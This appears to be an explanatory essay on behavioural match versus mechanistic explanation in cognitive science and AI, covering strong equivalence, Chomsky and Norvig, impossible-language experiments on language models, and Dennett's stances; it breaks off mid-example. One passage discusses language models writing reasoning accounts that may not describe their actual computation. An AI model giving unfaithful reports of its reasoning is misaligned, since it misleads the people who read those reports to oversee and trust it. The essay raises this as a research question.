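# How closely a model must match a mind's behaviour before it explains how that mind works

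## The question, and what it means for a model to match a mind

In psychology and artificial intelligence research, a model of a mind is a theory or working program whose outputs researchers compare with those of a person, an animal or another machine. They usually judge it first by its behavioural match, which is how closely its outputs agree with those of the system it models over a stated set of inputs and measures. A good match is useful for prediction, but it may not explain how the system produces its behaviour, because very different processes can have the same outputs. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1960s about how close the match must be, and on what kinds of evidence, before a model counts as an explanation of how the system works.

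### Two programs that add

Two programs can add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 in different ways. The first uses a table of 10,000 sums worked out beforehand, with a hundred rows and a hundred columns. Given 47 and 38, it goes to row 47, column 38, and prints the number there, 85. The second adds the way children learn to at school. Given the same numbers, it adds the units, 7 and 8, to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, and prints 85. The programs give the same answers for all 10,000 pairs, so nobody who saw only the answers could tell which program was running.

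Timing the two programs would help tell them apart. The table program takes one step for any pair (assuming its memory reaches every cell equally fast), while the carrying program takes slightly longer over 47 + 38 than over 41 + 38, which needs no carry. Damage also distinguishes them. Erasing the table's cell for 47 + 38 makes only that sum fail, and even 38 + 47 still works because it has its own cell. Disabling the carry from units to tens makes 4,500 of the 10,000 sums come out ten too low, so that 47 + 38 gives 75. Given 347 + 238, the table program has no entry to look up, but the carrying program repeats its steps for one more column and prints 585.

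Within its range, the first program predicts the second's output perfectly, but it does not explain the second. An explanation has to include the mechanism, meaning the internal parts, states and steps that produce the behaviour, and the first program leaves this out. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales will give the same products as a person multiplying numbers, but most people do not multiply by sliding sticks. An even emptier way to match the outputs would be to "explain" how people answer questions by positing a function that maps every question to its answer. Green, reporting an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, remarks that this would be vacuous.

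### Weak and strong equivalence

According to Miłkowski's *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science*, Fodor's *Psychological Explanation* (1968) distinguishes two ways a simulation can match the thing it simulates. The simulation is weakly equivalent if the two agree in inputs and outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also share the causal process in between. Miłkowski adds that only strongly equivalent simulations really explain. A simulation that is only weakly equivalent confirms what people seldom doubted, that a different process can produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

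Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* gives a stricter definition. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and, for any system able to run both, every intermediate state S of the first has exactly one counterpart f(S) in the second, such that whenever the first goes from S₁ to S₂, the second goes from f(S₁) to f(S₂). The two adding programs don't meet this definition, because the carrying program passes through a state in which the carry is 1, and that state has no counterpart in the table program.

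The philosopher Owen Flanagan thinks an explanation need not meet so high a standard. In his example, a computer answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 to the inputs 1 to 6. The formula (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n fits these answers and correctly predicts the next, 727. Then the programmer reveals that the computer ends each calculation by adding 2n − n instead of n. Flanagan would still count both formulas as explanations, because he thinks it is too much to require the steps the machine really takes. Buller replies that the formulas contradict each other as hypotheses about the machine. Only one of them includes doubling n and then subtracting n, and the machine goes through only one of these sequences of states.

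Buller is right about that, but the example also shows that whether two systems match depends on grain, the level of detail at which one compares them. Anybody who treats "add n, however you come by it" as a single step will find no difference between the formulas. Miłkowski gives the example of the IBM 7090, a transistorised version of the IBM 709 that ran the same software, routine for routine. The two computers differed in speed, and transistors fail in different ways from the 709's vacuum tubes. They are strongly equivalent at the grain of the software but not at the grain of the electronics. So saying that two systems use "the same procedure" means little unless one specifies the grain.

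The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who made strong equivalence the standard for models of thinking, called the choice of grain the problem of the level of aggregation. In the chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture*, Pylyshyn (1984) quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of computer models of problem-solving, on two ways of getting it wrong. If the steps are too coarse, one of them may hide the processing that matters. If they are too fine, each choice looks arbitrary because the description leaves out the larger plan behind it. Pylyshyn's own rule is that a basic step must not contain any processing that itself needs explaining. The carrying program, for example, has to get 7 + 8 = 15 from somewhere, and if it reads the sum off a small table of single-digit sums, then at that grain it too is a look-up program.

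David Marr, who studied vision, brought a related scheme into general use in 1982. *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991) lists his levels of analysis as the computational, the algorithmic and the implementational, which are roughly what problem a system solves, what method it uses, and what it is physically made of. The two adding programs agree at the first level and differ at the second, while the two IBM machines differ only at the third. Pylyshyn had three very similar levels, which he applies in *What is Cognitive Science?* to a calculator. Explaining why its printing is faint requires facts about ink and electricity. Explaining why it takes longer to compute the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, and why the logarithm of 1 is especially quick, requires facts about its method, including whether it has some results stored. McClamrock finds the three-way division promising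 but misleading.

### What behaviour can rule out

An observer who cannot inspect a system's inner workings can still use several kinds of behavioural evidence. Roughly from the least to the most strict, these are overall accuracy, errors on individual items, response times, behaviour outside the range used to fit the model, and responses to interventions.

Comparing overall accuracy rules out models that cannot do the task, or that do it far better than the people they are supposed to resemble. It rules out little else, since two systems that each score 90 per cent may fail on entirely different questions. A judge's general impression is hardly stronger evidence. Dawson (2022), in *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, recalls two examples. Psychiatrists could not reliably tell the conversation of a program called PARRY from that of paranoid patients, and some users took another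 program, ELIZA, for a human therapist although it only fitted their sentences into templates.

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, call matching human errors image by image a much stricter requirement than matching accuracy. If a person and a network each misname ten of the same hundred pictures, and their errors are independent, they should have about one misnamed picture in common. If they have eight in common, there must be a reason, though it may only be that those eight pictures are blurred. Errors are most informative when they have a pattern. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, will get 25 for 52 − 37 and make the same kind of error on other problems that require borrowing. Pylyshyn describes work on a model named BUGGY that examined only children's errors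 in arithmetic, chiefly subtraction. He reports that explaining what had looked like random slips required a large number of very detailed rules.

Buller points out that if several rival theories all reproduce a person's answers perfectly, including the wrong ones, errors can't show which theory is right. This limit applies only to models that match every answer, and errors are a good way to find the ones that don't.

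Response times can distinguish between models that give the same answers. In 1966 Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and asked whether it had been on the list. If people search memory item by item and stop when they find the digit, they will search only about half the list on average before answering "yes", so each extra item should add half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no". If they always search the whole list, each extra item should add the same time to both. Sternberg found that "yes" and "no" times rose at the same rate, and that the digit's position in the list made no difference. He could therefore reject the model in which people stop at a match, even though both models predict the same answers.

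However, inferring a procedure's steps from how long it takes requires an assumption. Buller points out that a procedure on paper has no duration, and that the same procedure may run quickly on one machine and slowly on another. He argues that times can favour one theory over another only if each type of computational state always corresponds to one type of brain state, which many philosophers of mind were unwilling to grant.

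A model can also fit every observation so far and still fail on a new kind of input. Someone who had tried Flanagan's computer only on the numbers 1 to 5 would have concluded that it copies its input. Wichmann and Geirhos note that modellers have moved from fitting existing data to predicting new data, which is a harder test. It is harder still when the new inputs differ in kind from the old ones, as three-digit numbers do for the table program. Such tests catch models that have stored or interpolated their answers, but they can't detect a different method that happens to be correct everywhere. For example, no input to Flanagan's computer can distinguish n from 2n − n.

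That requires an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or an internal state to see what depends on it. If the stored value of 2n is set to zero just before the subtraction, the output of one version of the machine changes; the other version has no such value to set. Breaking the carry was also an intervention. Zhao and colleagues explain why models without a mechanism handle interventions badly. A barometer reading predicts the weather without producing it, and a model that only predicts can usually be trusted only as far as its predictions can be checked against observed outcomes, so it gives little guidance about a change nobody has tried. Even interventions can reveal a mechanism only at the level of detail at which the experimenter can make changes. Pylyshyn observes that evidence may show that a step contains smaller steps, but that nothing guarantees the analysis has gone far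 enough.

Someone could keep patching the table program to preserve it as a model of the carrying program. Adding a short pause whenever the units add up to more than nine would make the times match. A table of a million cells would cover three-digit numbers, and a second table of wrong answers, switched in at the right moment, would copy the effect of a broken carry. After enough patches, only a very small difference would remain between the imitation and the original. Theorists disagree about whether that difference matters. Noam Chomsky wants a theory to be true of what is in the speaker's head, while Daniel Dennett gives much more weight to a pattern that predicts reliably. Pylyshyn's *Rules and Representations* (1988) credits Chomsky with bringing scientific realism back into psychology.

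### Asking the system how it did it

An easier way to learn about intermediate steps is to ask people about them. Newell and Simon had people think aloud while they solved problems, and based their models partly on the transcripts. Pylyshyn thought the method was valuable for slow, deliberate tasks, but warned that people leave steps out and may rationalise afterwards.

The case against such reports is stronger than that warning suggests. Buller cites 1977 experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people consistently failed to mention things that had been shown to influence their responses. Other people, who had only read a description of the experiment, predicted the same explanations that the participants gave. The readers could not have observed the mental process, so the participants were probably doing what the readers did, which was to name something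 that would plausibly lead a person to respond that way. K. Anders Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 that this need not hold for deliberate thinking, which leaves traces in short-term memory that people can report as they go. Buller accepts that they may be right, but adds that even an accurate report lacks detail. For example, a student who says "I saw that I could apply this rule to lines 1 and 3" has not explained how they saw it.

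The same difficulty now arises with machines that produce fluent English. A language model is a neural network, trained on a great deal of text, that takes a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. A system's report of its reasoning is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer.

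The adding programs illustrate the last definition. Suppose both print "7 and 8 make 15, write 5, carry 1" as their working. The sentence is a faithful report of what the carrying program did. The table program could print it too, if its author had stored it beside the 85, but it would be a false report of how that program got its answer, even though the answer and the arithmetic are correct. A chain of thought is harder to judge than either, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. The written reasoning may therefore help produce the answer, or the network may have reached the answer another way, and the text can read the same in both cases.

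People read a language model's explanations of its answers to decide whether to trust the answers, and sometimes to check whether the model is doing something it should not. But language models train on a vast number of human explanations, including schoolbook accounts of how to carry digits in addition, so a model can write a convincing account of carrying whether or not anything in its network carries. Such an account matches people's behaviour in that it sounds like the way they talk about adding. To find out whether it is also true of the network, someone has to test it against the network's computation.

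## Two grammars for the same sentences: Chomsky on matching behaviour

Linguists use "grammar" to mean a set of rules that builds every sentence of a language and nothing else. Two grammars can build the same sentences but fit the parts of each one together differently, much as the table program and the carrying program give the same answer to every sum. Noam Chomsky, the leading figure in the study of such grammars since the 1950s, thinks linguistics is about how the parts fit together.

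### One string, two structures

Consider a language whose only sentences are digits with minus signs between them, such as 5, 9 − 4 and 8 − 3 − 2. Here are two grammars for it, with E for an expression, D for any digit, and an arrow for "may consist of":

- Grammar A: E → D, and E → E − D
- Grammar B: E → D, and E → D − E

Both grammars let an expression be a single digit. Both also have a rule that adds a minus sign and a digit to an expression, on the right in A and on the left in B. So both generate exactly the strings that alternate digits and minus signs and that start and end with a digit.

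But they give 8 − 3 − 2 different structures. Under A, a long expression is a shorter expression followed by a minus sign and one digit, so the structure is [8 − 3] − 2 and the value is 5 − 2 = 3. Under B, the single digit comes first, so the structure is 8 − [3 − 2] and the value is 8 − 1 = 7.

A grammar's weak generative capacity is the set of strings it generates, and its strong generative capacity is the set of structures it generates. A and B generate the same strings but different structures, so they are weakly but not strongly equivalent. Strong equivalence between grammars is looser than Buller's strong equivalence between procedures, because it requires the same structures but does not specify the steps by which a speaker arrives at them.

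Chomsky (2007), in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, wrote that only the structures matter for the study of human language, since the structure, not the string, connects with thought. Katz (2012), in *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, an interview for *The Atlantic*, records one of his examples: "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim". Listeners connect "instinctively" with "swim", although "fly" is closer and would make better sense. They go by the structure, in which "swim" is the main verb and "fly" only helps to describe the eagles. Chomsky also doubts that a human language has a definite set of strings, because people often use and understand sentences that are deviant in some way.

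Asking somebody what 8 − 3 − 2 is can show which grammar of subtraction they have, but only because the two groupings give different answers. With addition, 8 + 3 + 2 is 13 on either grouping, so neither the strings nor the answers would show which grammar somebody has.

### What a speaker knows and what a speaker does

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. Performance also depends on memory, attention and tiredness. Somebody who loses track halfway through a long sentence still knows English. A grammar is a theory of competence, so a recording of everything a person said in a year would mix evidence about their grammar with evidence about many other things.

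In the interview with Katz, Chomsky explained the distinction with arithmetic. Peano's axioms, a short list of basic rules for whole numbers, determine the result of every sum without specifying any steps for working it out. People need a procedure to use this knowledge, and they can choose from several. In kindergarten, Chomsky learned to add 7 and 6 by seeing how much the 7 needs to make 10, then adding what is left of the 6. That leaves 3 and makes 13, but in the printed interview he has 4 left and gets 14. The slip illustrates his point, since nobody would conclude from it that his knowledge of arithmetic differs from everyone else's.

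Chomsky concluded that Marr's algorithmic level applies to the use of knowledge of language but not to the knowledge itself. If so, even a correct grammar would be only part of a mechanism. It would specify which structures a speaker's mind gives to sentences, but not how the speaker builds them while listening or talking.

In *Current Issues in Linguistic Theory*, and again in *Aspects* a year later, Chomsky distinguished three levels of success for theories of this kind. A grammar is observationally adequate if it gets the observed sentences right. It is descriptively adequate if it also captures the speaker's competence, including the structures the speaker assigns to sentences. Explanatory adequacy applies to a general theory of language, not to a single grammar. A theory has it if it explains how children arrive at the descriptively adequate grammar from the sentences they hear, rather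 than at another grammar that fits the same sentences.

Suppose the children of a village learn the subtraction language from hearing expressions read aloud, and all of them later say that 8 − 3 − 2 is 3. Grammars A and B are both observationally adequate for the expressions the children heard, but only A is descriptively adequate. An explanatorily adequate theory would also have to explain why no child ended up with B. The reason might be that children are born with a tendency to group from the left. Chomsky uses the term "universal grammar" for the theory of the genetic component of the language faculty, whatever that component turns out to be.

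A perfect match to a corpus, a collection of recorded speech or text, guarantees only observational adequacy. A and B would equally fit any number of subtractions written without answers. So would a third grammar with the rules E → D and E → E − E, which allows both groupings, and so would a bare list of the expressions in the corpus. A model could therefore match such a corpus exactly and still give the wrong structure to every expression with more than two digits. A real corpus usually contains some indirect evidence of structure, as this one would if somebody had written "= 3" after a few of the subtractions. The reason to prefer A would then be that evidence, not the size of the corpus or the closeness of the match.

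### Quine's challenge and Evans's answer

In "Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory" (1970), the philosopher W. V. Quine asked what it could mean to say that a speaker has one of two such grammars and not the other. He distinguished behaviour that merely fits a rule, as a falling stone fits the law of gravity, from behaviour guided by a rule, as when a student applies a memorised rule of Latin. Ordinary speakers cannot state the grammar of their language, so Chomsky needs something in between, a rule that guides people who don't know they have it. But if two grammars generate the same strings, a speaker's judgements about which strings are acceptable will fit both. Quine thought any real difference must appear in some other disposition to behave, and he wanted linguists to specify which.

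Chomsky replied that the problem is not special to language. In every science the evidence so far fits more than one theory, and physicists respond by looking for more evidence, not by deciding that there is no fact to discover. He compared the linguist to an astronomer who works out what is happening inside the sun from the light that leaves its surface. He listed acquisition, aphasia (loss of language through brain damage), neuroscience and biochemistry as possible sources of evidence beyond strings, and added that anything else might serve.

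The adding programs support Chomsky's view that there is a fact about which grammar a speaker uses, since a computer can be running one program and not the other. Quine's demand for a method was still fair, because the advice to look for more evidence does not specify what would count as evidence for grammar A.

In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences like "Ann runs". One theory of the language has a hundred rules, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21 rules: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings to the hundred sentences. Evans proposed that a speaker tacitly knows the 21 rules if, for each word, a single state in the speaker causes them to understand all ten sentences containing it.

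This has testable consequences. A speaker with the 21 rules who learns the name "Ann" from two or three sentences should understand the rest without further teaching, whereas a speaker with the hundred rules would have to learn each one separately. If brain damage destroys the first speaker's state for "Ann", that speaker should lose all ten sentences about her at once, but the second speaker could lose "Ann runs" and keep "Ann sings".

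Evans's test works because the two theories differ in how many sentences depend on the same part. It helps much less with grammars A and B. Each has one rule for single digits and one for everything longer, so a speaker who lost the rule for longer expressions would be left with single digits under either grammar. Learning would not distinguish them either, since in both grammars one rule produces expressions of any length.

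Evidence from memory and timing might better distinguish the two grammars, even for addition. If someone reads out 8 + 3 + 2 + 4, a listener with grammar A can keep a running total of 11, then 13, then 17. A listener with grammar B must add the last pair first, and so has to remember all the digits until the end. The second listener should therefore start to fail at shorter sums than the first. This inference assumes that people calculate as soon as their grammar allows and that nobody with grammar B regroups the sum to save effort. Such evidence therefore supports a claim about competence only when combined with a theory of performance.

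### Chomsky and Norvig on statistical models

By 2011, programs trained on large amounts of text had largely replaced hand-written grammars in language technology. Chomsky criticised these programs at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, having already attacked artificial intelligence research in a 1978 debate at Tufts University. Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* lists the other panellists as Marvin Minsky, Patrick Winston, Emilio Bizzi, Barbara Partee and Sydney Brenner. When the psychologist Steven Pinker asked about the success of probabilistic models, Chomsky answered that the field had an idea of success that was new in the history of science and "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data".

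In the interview with Katz, Chomsky gave the extreme example of someone who films what happens outside a window, feeds endless hours of the video into the biggest available computer, and predicts what will happen there next better than any physics department could. He objected that this person would not have learned any physics. In the same way, he said, better and better statistics can approximate the archives of *The Wall Street Journal* while "you learn nothing about the language". The same objection would apply to Centaur, a more recent language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments.

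Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied at length in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He agrees that engineering success is not the goal of science, but counts it as evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. He also agrees that nobody can understand billions of parameters by reading them one at a time, but says researchers can still learn from where a model succeeds and fails.

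Part of the dispute is factual, and on that part Norvig has the stronger case. In 1957 Chomsky pointed out that English speakers had never encountered "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" or the same words in reverse order, yet only the first is grammatical. He used the pair to argue against statistical models of word sequences. Fernando Pereira later trained such a model, with word categories added, on newspaper text, and it made the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the other. Norvig tried a cruder model on books printed from 1800 to 1954, which predate Chomsky's sentence, and the grammatical version was still about 10,000 times more probable.

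Chomsky had a sounder objection to models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. In "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", enough repetitions of "ever" will put "she" outside that range, leaving the model without the information needed to predict "fiddles" rather than "fiddle". Norvig accepts this but points out that it rules out only one kind of statistical model. A probabilistic grammar, which builds trees and attaches probabilities to its rules, does not have this problem.

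Counting can also show that a rule is bad. In a corpus of a trillion words, Norvig found that "I before E" holds for 79.3 per cent of cases. Adding "except after C" lowers the figure to 75.3 per cent, because words with "cie", such as "science" and "species", outnumber those with "cei" by almost three to one. He concedes that using a large table of letter sequences would produce correct spellings far more often than either rule, but would give no concise insight into spelling, which would require facts about sounds, syllables and word origins.

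His argument about explanation itself is less convincing. When the justices of the US Supreme Court convene, each shakes hands with every other. Norvig gives three ways to find the number of handshakes among n justices. One can calculate n(n − 1)/2, or add up, for each justice, the number of more junior colleagues, or read the answer from a table that runs from no justices to nine. He says that these are all the same theory, because they give the same number for every possible n, and that any preference for one of them rests on something other than the theory. He does add that the formulas would be more useful if Congress created a tenth seat. (There would be 45 handshakes, and the table stops at 36.)

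That is reasonable if the subject is handshakes. But as accounts of how a clerk works out the number each morning, the three are as different as the two adding programs, and Chomsky is interested in the clerk. Norvig quotes a passage from *Aspects* in which Chomsky calls linguistics "concerned with discovering a mental reality underlying actual behavior" and adds that observed speech may be evidence but is not the subject matter. Norvig objects that Laplace would never have excluded observations of the planets from the subject matter of orbital mechanics. But Laplace's subject was the planets, and the observations were his evidence, just as Chomsky's subject is the mind and observed speech is evidence about it.

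Chomsky goes too far in the other direction. His window example assumes that a system which predicts well from data has nothing like physics inside it, but nobody could establish that from its outputs alone. A program that predicts the next word may need to keep track of the subject of a sentence, and researchers can look inside it to find out whether it does. It remains open whether this will teach them anything about language. Chomsky also understates what physics can do. A physicist can predict what will happen to a piano pushed out of the window, even though there are no pianos in the video.

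### Languages that children could not learn

In March 2023 Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the philosopher Jeffrey Watumull made a claim that is easier to test. They wrote in *The New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility" (quoted in Bowers and Mitchell, 2025, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*). An impossible language breaks the limits that universal grammar is supposed to set. One example is a language that negates a sentence by changing its third word, whatever that word is. If children have such limits and language models do not, a model's success with English has little to do with why children learn English, because the model would have learned an impossible language too. The objection concerns explanatory adequacy, and testing it means comparing how well a model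 learns possible and impossible languages.

The essay linked to one experiment, a 2020 paper by Mitchell and Bowers on an older type of neural network. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, carried out the first large test. They started from BabyLM, a dataset of about 100 million words of English meant to approximate what a child hears, and made impossible languages by applying a rule to each sentence:

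- In the shuffled languages, the tokens come in a new order. The order may be random every time, or fixed by the number of tokens in the sentence, or scrambled only within windows of 3, 5 or 10 tokens. In one version all the even-numbered tokens come before the odd-numbered ones.
- In the reversed languages, either the whole sentence runs backwards or only the part after a randomly placed marker does.
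- In the counting languages, the verb loses its ending and a marker for singular or plural appears four tokens or four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

They trained GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, from scratch on each language and on a matching version of ordinary English. They repeated the training five times per language with different random starting points, each time for 3,000 steps, or ten to twelve passes through the data. They then measured perplexity on 10,000 unseen sentences. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

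Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity in each group, and the differences were clear after about 500 steps. Random shuffling was the hardest to learn, followed by the shuffles that depend on sentence length and then by the window shuffles, where smaller windows were easier. These results contradict the claim of "equal facility". But the reversed languages came much closer to English, and Kallini and colleagues describe the differences among the counting languages as quite minimal. The counting languages matter most here because Chomsky says human grammars never use rules that count words.

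A closer test of those languages did find a gap. Kallini and colleagues measured the surprisal of the singular and plural markers (−log₂ p for a token of probability p) and found it lowest when the marker came directly after the verb. The networks had also learned the counting rules, but less well. The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the test does not compare counting with structure. A marker directly after the verb also follows a counting rule, with a count of zero, so the result may only show that short distances are easier than long ones.

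Bowers and Mitchell object that the difficult languages are hard to learn for uninteresting reasons. A random shuffle has no order to learn, and a shuffle that depends on sentence length amounts to a different language for each length. They add that any learner must do badly on something, so failures prove little, but success with even some impossible languages refutes the claim that these models learn as people do.

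They are clearly right about the random shuffle, which adds disorder that no learner could predict. But the shuffles that depend on length lose no information, since anyone with the key could turn the sentences back into English. An ideal predictor would therefore do as well on them as on English, so the gap must come from some bias in GPT-2. Kallini and colleagues suggest a bias towards information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. That would also explain why reversal does so little harm, since neighbouring words remain neighbours. But this bias concerns linear distance, which Chomsky claims human grammar ignores in favour of structure. GPT-2 could learn English more easily than scrambled English, as people surely do, but for a different reason from theirs.

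Later experiments with other languages have had mixed results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 small on the same sentences in 12 languages. In 11, the real language had a lower average perplexity than all of its shuffled and reversed versions at every checkpoint. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But when they pooled the languages, perplexity did not cleanly separate the real ones from the impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in windows of three tokens. Children learn Arabic without trouble, so perplexity cannot directly measure what people can learn.

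Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found even less of a difference. They made six alterations to each of nine languages and compared the learning curves. The real language did better in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). This count treats large and tiny gaps alike, and one of the alterations only swapped the first and third tokens of each sentence. They used about 81 hours of computing time, an hour for each of 81 datasets, which suggests a single training run per dataset, so the direction of a small gap may be due to chance. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their different tokeniser and training schedule might explain why they disagree with earlier work, but they argue that a real link between learning curves and human language should not depend on such choices.

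Three studies of GPT-2 found different results for reversed text, which suggests that the evidence is fragile. Kallini and colleagues found a small disadvantage for reversed English. Ziv and colleagues found none in seven of their nine languages. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reported a final loss, a measure of prediction error, of 0.83 for natural language and 1.81 for reversed text, but with only one training run for each.

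GPT-2 is also very small by current standards. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, repeated the comparison with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher, in percent, perplexity was on each impossible language than on the matching ordinary English.

| Alteration to English | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
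|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-numbered tokens first | 30.3 | 13.3 | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| Shuffle fixed by sentence length | 58.3 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 17.0 |
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 33.6 | 39.4 | 39.3 |
| Reversal after a marker | 9.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models come close to mastering impossible languages, provided the alteration is not random, and that this supports Chomsky. The largest model does learn the reversal and counting languages almost as easily as the unaltered one. But size is probably not the main reason. Most of the fall in each row comes between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, and the figure for the length-dependent shuffle does not fall at all from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The Qwen models had trained on about 18 trillion tokens before they were given any impossible language, so unlike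 a child learning a first language, they were learning a distorted form of something they had already learned.

The nearest human parallel is an adult learning an invented language, and the evidence from such cases is awkward for both sides. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, recall a 2003 brain-imaging study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, whose participants learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and as fast as real Italian. Judged by their learning curves, then, these people also learned possible and impossible languages nearly equally well. In the interview with Katz, Chomsky's argument from such experiments depends instead on brain activity. He says that people can master a rule such as "change the third word", but that the usual language areas of the brain are not active when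 they do, so they seem to be treating it as a puzzle.

Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, note that nobody could ethically raise children on impossible languages alone. They propose instead to train language models on matched pairs of possible and impossible languages, and eventually to use the models' behaviour as evidence about which languages are humanly possible. That last step would need independent reasons to think the models' biases match people's, which learning curves have not provided.

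If the human difference lies in how people process the rules, the corresponding test for a network is to examine its internal states. Kallini and colleagues did this for the counting languages. They ran a trained network on the start of a sentence with a singular subject and again with a plural one, copied an internal state from the plural run into the singular run, and checked whether the plural marker became the more probable. Up to about the third of the network's twelve layers, copying the state at the subject had this effect. In later layers, the state had to come from the last token before the marker. The pattern was the same whether the marker came directly after the verb or four tokens or words later, although the network with the ordinary rule reached nearly 100 per cent on this test earlier in training. Kallini and colleagues call this a natural solution to an unnatural pattern.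 At this level of detail, they therefore found no sign in GPT-2 of the separate treatment that Chomsky reports in people.

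## A chess program and its queen: Dennett on patterns in behaviour

Chomsky wants to know which rules a speaker's mind contains. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a claim about what someone believes can be true, and useful for prediction, even if no separate part of the brain corresponds to that belief. His best-known example comes from "A Cure for the Common Code?", a 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. He recalled hearing a designer of chess programs say, as a criticism, that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful to opponents, who could expect to chase the queen round the board. But that rule was not written anywhere in the program, in words or in code.

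Suppose a program scores each position partly by counting the squares its pieces can reach. After both sides have moved the king's pawn two squares, White's queen can reach 4 squares from its starting place and 13 from h5. Moving a knight to f3 raises that knight's count only from 3 to 5. The program will therefore tend to move its queen before its knights, which beginners learn not to do because the opponent can attack the queen while bringing out other pieces. This tendency comes from the formula for counting squares, since the program has no rule about queens or early moves.

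### Three ways to predict a move

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do, which he called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from the machine's physical state and the laws of physics. With complete knowledge of the circuits, they could calculate the next move, though the calculation would be absurdly long. They could also predict the effect of a power cut or a spilled drink.

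The design stance assumes that the machine works as its designers intended. A programmer with the code can predict the program's next move by applying the scoring formula by hand, without knowing anything about transistors, but the prediction will be wrong if a chip has overheated.

Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the program as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and infer that it will probably take an undefended rook. Any chess player can reason like this without seeing the code. An opponent who also assumes that this program thinks it should get its queen out early will predict its openings better.

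Predictions that take less calculation are also riskier. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) estimated that the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves in chess, which leaves three in a position with 30. He thought that where the stances disagree, people should trust the physical stance over the design stance, and the design stance over the intentional stance, if they can do the calculation.

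He showed all three at work on something with no hidden parts, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Anyone can predict the whole grid perfectly from the physical stance by applying this rule to each cell. But some groups of cells, such as the five-cell glider, travel across the grid, and others, called eaters, destroy a glider in four ticks. Someone who knows these objects can predict what a large region will do without checking every cell, as long as no stray cells that are on interfere.

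In principle, people could build a universal computer out of such objects and run a chess program on it. William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing version would need about 10 trillion cells, enough to fill a screen three kilometres across with cells a millimetre wide. It would look like a haze to someone far enough away to see it all. An observer who realised the haze was playing chess could predict its next configuration by working out a good move for White, instead of tracking trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks.

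### When a pattern is real

Dennett used the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness to distinguish the chess interpretation from a fanciful one, such as telling fortunes from the dots. Under that definition, a series is random if no exact description of it is shorter than a list of all its items. Dennett concluded that a series has a real pattern if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

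Dennett's example is a frame of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the frame has five black bars. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, but a short sentence about the bars fully describes a perfect frame. Dennett then made six imperfect frames by letting random noise change some of the dots, from 1 per cent in the cleanest frame to 50 per cent in the worst. An exact description of one of these frames needs the sentence about the bars and a list of the exceptions.

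How much this saves depends on how one codes the exceptions. Giving an exception's position as a number from 1 to 900 takes 10 bits, because 9 bits provide only 512 numbers. If 1 per cent of the dots are flipped, the 9 exceptions take 90 bits. If 10 per cent are flipped, the 90 exceptions take 900 bits, so the description saves nothing.

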